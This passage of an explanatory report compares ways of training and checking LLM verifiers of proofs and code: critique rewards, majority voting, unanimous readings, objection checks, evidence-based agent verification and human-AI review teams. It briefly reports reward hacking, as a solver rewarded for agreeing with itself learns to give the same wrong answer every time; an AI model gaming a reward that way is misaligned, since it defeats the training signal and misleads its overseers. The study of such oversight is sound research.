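| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 14 billion parameters | Average accuracy on two benchmarks of answer pairs | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30 billion parameters | The same | 80.3 | 84.6 |
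| Kong and colleagues, 35 billion parameters | Balanced F1 on whole proofs | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 12 billion parameters | Accuracy on answer pairs | 76.7 | 77.7 |

Verdicts improved in every row, but by uneven amounts. In the last row, Li and colleagues improved verdicts by one point and reduced unreliable critiques by much more. Shao and colleagues saw a clear rise in critique grades and no change in verdict accuracy, so better critiques evidently don't guarantee better verdicts.

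The results on mathematics alone were mixed. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 92.6% to 95.7% on the mathematics part of one benchmark and from 78.6% to 91.1% on the mathematics part of the other. The published percentages fit a set of 56 questions for the second benchmark, so the second gain is about seven more correct choices. The 30-billion-parameter judge didn't improve on mathematics, going from 95.9% to 95.5% on the first benchmark and staying at 82.1% on the second. Its overall gain came from other subjects, including programming.

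During training, both rewards led to almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 choices. The difference appeared only on other benchmarks, which suggests that rewarding reasons mainly helps a judge with unfamiliar material. A developer who tests a verifier only on problems like those it trained on could therefore miss the benefit. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train another model. On creative writing, the model trained with the reason-rewarded judge scored 69.1, compared with 62.0 for the model trained with the other judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, a difference within the margin of error.

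Kong and colleagues' comparison is closest to step verification, since their verifier has to locate errors in a proof. It shows in more detail what each kind of training changed. The last column is $d'$, the measure of discrimination used above for code review, calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.7 |
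| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and critique | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.0 |
| The same, with more flawed proofs and repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.6 |

Rewarding the verdict mostly made the verifier stricter. It caught more invalid proofs but rejected more valid ones, and it hardly got better at telling them apart. Rewarding the critique as well improved this a little. The test was small, so the gain of 4.8 points on invalid proofs could come from two or three proofs. Changing the training data made a much larger difference than changing the reward.

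Verdicts can also improve without any reward for the critique. In *ProofVerifier*, accuracy on held-out proofs rose throughout training, although nothing checked whether the critiques were true. Yang and colleagues used their verifiers to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. When the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier had only learned to imitate filtered critiques, its chosen answer was right 55.5% of the time, no better than a majority vote among the solutions (55.7%). Training with the verdict-only reward raised this to 58.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter verifier, the reward raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.0%. Verdict rewards may therefore be enough for a developer who needs only a better choice among solutions, provided the training data is balanced.

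Rewarding the critique without the verdict doesn't work. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried this, the judge listed reasons that matched the human ones and then chose an answer that contradicted them.

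## Can a second reader catch a bad critique?

Training doesn't remove every bad critique, so a developer may want a second reader to check each critique before anyone acts on it. Suppose a verifier rejects step 1 of the shirt solution, "The sale price is 80% of the original price", because "a 20% discount takes 20 dollars off". The table shows how four kinds of second reader would respond to this objection.

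| Second reader | What it does | When the objection survives |
|---|---|---|
| The same verifier, run again | Judges step 1 afresh, without seeing the objection | Most runs misread the discount the same way |
| A critic of the critique | Reads the objection and judges whether it is right | The critic also takes 20% to mean 20 dollars |
| A check of each claim | Looks for a 20-dollar discount in the problem | No source settles the claim |
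| A person | Reads the objection and decides whether to believe it | The person trusts the verifier and doesn't check |

### What voting repairs

The cheapest second reader to set up is the same verifier, because the developer only has to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose it misjudges 30% of steps and its errors are independent from run to run. A majority of five runs is wrong when at least three of them err:

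$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.16.$$

Five runs therefore cut the error rate from 30% to about 16%, and fifteen would cut it to about 5%.

Voting helps much less when the runs share errors. Suppose the verifier always misjudges 20% of steps and misjudges the others 12.5% of the time. Its overall error rate is still 30%, but a vote of five only lowers it to about 21%, and more runs can't lower it below 20%. Voting can also do harm, because it returns the verifier's most common verdict. On a step that the verifier misjudges in 70% of its runs, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time.

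In practice, readings share errors. When Rahman and colleagues took a vote across sixteen readings, agreement with their own labels rose only from 76% to 89% of steps. If the errors had been independent, agreement would have reached about 99%. Most of the remaining disagreements must therefore come from mistakes that recur across readings, or from steps where the researchers' labels are debatable.

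A second review by the same model finds some new errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the originals reviewed the same text twice in separate sessions, and about half of the errors it found appeared in both reviews. Together, the two reviews found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by a strong model from the other developer did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The figures need replication because Song is the only author and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

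Agreement also loses its value once a model is rewarded for it. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a solver when its answer matched the most common answer among its own sixteen attempts. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with a reward based on the true answers. After about 150 training steps it collapsed, because the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### When every reading must agree

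A developer who worries more about missed errors than false alarms can require a proof to pass every reading. When DeepSeekMath-V2 searches for proofs of very hard problems, Shao and colleagues stop the search early only if a proof passes all 64 readings. The next table gives the chance that a proof passes five or 64 readings if the readings are independent.

| Chance that one reading objects | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes 64 of 64 |
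|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 53% |
| 3% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | practically never |

If a proof is flawed and each reading has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, five readings will usually miss it and 64 will almost certainly find it. But if each reading also has a 3% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound proof, only about 14% of sound proofs will pass all 64.

Shao and colleagues can lose most sound proofs because they need only one per problem. The model starts with 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its readings, and writes a new proof from each pair. This makes 512 new proofs a round, for up to 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 readings, one round takes 32,768 readings. If the pool held 64 sound proofs and each had a 14% chance of passing, at least one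 would almost certainly pass.

When the search pairs proofs with readings, it favours readings that report problems. This makes sense for flawed proofs, but if just one of 64 readings of a sound proof contains an invented objection, the model will probably receive that objection and may rewrite a correct argument to answer it.

Experts judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and eleven of the twelve from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs for these problems passed all 64 readings, so false alarms must have been rarer than 3% or concentrated on other proofs. Flawed proofs could also pass, because the same model wrote and read all the proofs, and an error it never notices would survive all 64 readings.

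### Checking the objection instead of counting it

In a majority vote, readers who miss a subtle flaw can outvote the one who finds it, while requiring unanimous approval lets a single reader who invents a flaw overrule all the others. Both methods count votes without checking whether the objection is true.

Shao and colleagues' automatic labelling does consider it. They needed labels for new proofs to train the verifier further, and the proofs had become too hard for people to label quickly. The procedure has three steps:

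1. The verifier reads each proof $n$ times and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 each time.
2. For every reading that reports a problem, the model checks $m$ times whether the problem is real. The reading counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid readings gave the lowest score that the proof received, the proof gets that score as its label. If the checks confirm no problem in any reading, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

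A made-up example shows what the checks add. Suppose a proof is read sixteen times, and each reading has a 10% chance of catching a flaw if there is one and a 3% chance of raising a false alarm if the proof is sound. Each objection then gets five checks, each correct 70% of the time. All the errors are independent.

| Rule | Flawed proof rejected | Sound proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10% | 3% |
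| Majority of sixteen readings | almost never | almost never |
| Any objection in sixteen readings | 81% | 39% |
| Any objection that most of its five checks confirm | 75% | 8% |

The last row corresponds to $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, the procedure would reject only about 0.3% of sound proofs, but it would reject only 39% of flawed ones and set aside another 36%. Under either setting, about a quarter of the flawed proofs would get the label 1 because the checks confirm no objection to them, and the verifier would learn from those labels that the proofs are sound.

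The method depends on objections being easier to check than to find. Shao and colleagues observed this when people used the verifier's objections to help label proofs, and they also found that models learn to check objections from fewer examples. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate. As with votes, checking an objection is less useful if the model repeats the mistake it made when raising it.

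*CAPE* (2025) applies a similar check to each reported issue and keeps only those that score above a threshold. Its verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without the check and 4% with it. No one seems to have replicated these figures, and they don't include real issues that the check threw out.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies the same idea to olympiad problems. A model writes a solution and improves it, and then a verifier writes a bug report. The verifier classifies each issue as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. Optionally, the model then reviews the report and deletes any item that isn't a real problem. The solver then revises the solution. If it disagrees with an item, it should rewrite the passage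 to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times in a row.

With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six olympiad problems. Without it, they scored between 21% and 38%, even when they could pick the best of 32 attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing the bug report, because the system also uses special prompts, extra rounds of revision and repeated runs.

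Huang and Yang give no error rates for the verifier or the review. They write that, in their experience, the verifier seldom misses critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it did miss. Repeated runs would help with errors it misses by chance, but not with errors it misses every time. They also found that an alleged critical error was not always critical but almost always showed that something needed revision. Some of the alleged gaps, though, were steps mathematicians would consider nearly trivial.

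### Votes and criticism compared

Rahman and colleagues made the most direct comparison of voting with criticism. They had Qwen3-32B verify about 64,000 solutions by several methods. They then trained a separate 14-billion-parameter verifier on each method's output and tested each one on ProcessBench.

Step agreement takes a majority vote on each step over sixteen verifications, and outcome agreement takes the same vote on only the final yes or no. In the criticism method, the model writes one verification, then a critique that looks for missed mistakes, wrongly rejected steps and faulty reasoning, and finally a version that merges the two. The hybrid method selects a verification by outcome agreement and then criticizes it.

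| Source of the training data | F1, verdicts only | F1, critiques and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Criticism of one reading | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome agreement | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome agreement, then criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step agreement | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One reading with the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Every form of second reading beat a single reading, and step agreement did best in both columns. But agreement takes sixteen readings, while criticism takes three passes. For verifiers that write critiques, step agreement gained 5.9 points over a single reading and criticism gained 2.3, so developers with little computing power might get more per pass from criticism. However, criticism lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7 when it followed outcome agreement. The model may have "corrected" verifications that were already right, but the drop is also small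 enough to be noise.

The scores measure the trained verifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about the second readings. They also can't show whether criticism improved the reasons more than voting did, because ProcessBench doesn't score the critiques. Criticism quite possibly did improve them more, because the critic reads the reasons and voting doesn't use them.

A weaker model can also supply the readings. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, step agreement still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1.

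### Checking each claim against its source

A critic that checks a verifier's critique can repeat the verifier's mistake because both are language models reading the same text. The risk is smaller if the critic sees only one claim and the passage that is supposed to support it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a system called Sauron, which judges whether an AI agent has met a list of requirements, such as "The saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data". The evidence comes from the files the agent leaves behind and a record of everything the agent did.

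One model, the investigator, searches these sources and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. If a claim is an exact value, a program retrieves the source and checks the value against it. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it using only the claim and the cited passage. The system returns rejected claims to the investigator with a reason. The investigator also proposes the verdict, which the system accepts only if the claims that passed support it.

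Sanayei and colleagues tested the system on 637 pairs of agent runs, one with a planted fault and one without. It caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The best simpler judge, which received the full record, caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

Most of this advantage doesn't come from checking the claims. On a smaller test, the full system had an F1 of 0.96 at spotting unmet requirements (a different F1 from the one in ProcessBench). Removing the claim checks lowered F1 to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. Hiding the record of the agent's actions from the investigator lowered F1 by 0.15, so access to that record evidently mattered more than having a second reader. The whole gain from checking came from claims that needed interpretation, and simple value comparisons added nothing measurable.

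The system disagreed with human judges on 65 of 2,586 requirements. In 48 of these cases, it read the requirement more strictly than the judges did, for instance by insisting on its literal wording. Only three of the 65 were about what the evidence showed. Kong and colleagues likewise blamed strictness for almost all of GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs, and checking facts can't settle how strict a verifier should be.

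No one seems to have applied this design to mathematical steps, but it would remove some false objections. A calculation would refute "0.8 × 50 is 45", and the text of the problem would refute "the problem gives 40 dollars as the original price". But the objection "the step doesn't show that 0.8 is not zero" would pass, because it is true and only its importance is in dispute. Marro and colleagues require evidence only from a critic who claims an error, while Sauron also requires it for approvals, which make up most of a step verifier's verdicts. The final check would have to reject approvals that only restate the step, such as "The step carries out the division from step 2 and obtains 48".

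### What people do with a model's critique

People can reject an objection that every run of the verifier would repeat, but only if they check it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested how well people and a model critic work together. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on short programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a critique had found it. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote other reviews, typically spending about 50 minutes on each.

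CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported many more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors in the team condition started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams' reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the contractors' own, so the contractors seem to have filtered out only some of CriticGPT's false reports.

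Longer critiques caught more bugs and invented more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. The researchers couldn't say which value was best, because that depends on how much an invented bug harms the reader.

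Another of their experiments shows why that harm is hard to measure. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated "flawless", and people re-examined the ones in which it reported a problem. Shown the critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. CriticGPT probably found real errors that the first raters had missed, but some of the difference could come from people who accepted a convincing objection without confirming it.

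CriticGPT is two years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current critics. A limited search found no later study of how often a confident but wrong critique of a mathematical step misleads people. Studies of other tasks suggest such critiques often would. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's two candidate answers. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

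Letting people do their own research didn't protect them either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people long answers by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. People were more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and may have looked for support more than for mistakes. In a separate experiment, people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, although not overall. A step verifier could similarly write the best case for a step next to its objection to that step.

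People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged, with a model's help, whether statements were deceptive. They were right 76% of the time, while the model alone was right 90%. People might also reject a correct objection to a reasoning step, especially if the step seems obvious to them.

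People can improve on an AI checker's accuracy by judging the cases where it is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model. Their AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of runs that agreed with the majority served as its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

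Giving these people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. The evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much. For step 3 of the shirt solution, the equivalent would be to show a person the calculation 0.8 × 48 = 38.4 next to the price of 40 dollars, without the verifier's verdict or argument.

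Routing by split votes misses mistakes that every run makes, because the votes don't split and the developer accepts the wrong verdict without human review. Sending people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well would at least show how common such mistakes are.

The most useful kind of help also changed as Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience. The evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and seeing the fact-checker's conclusions made them less accurate. A developer who tests a critique display only on newcomers may therefore choose one that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.
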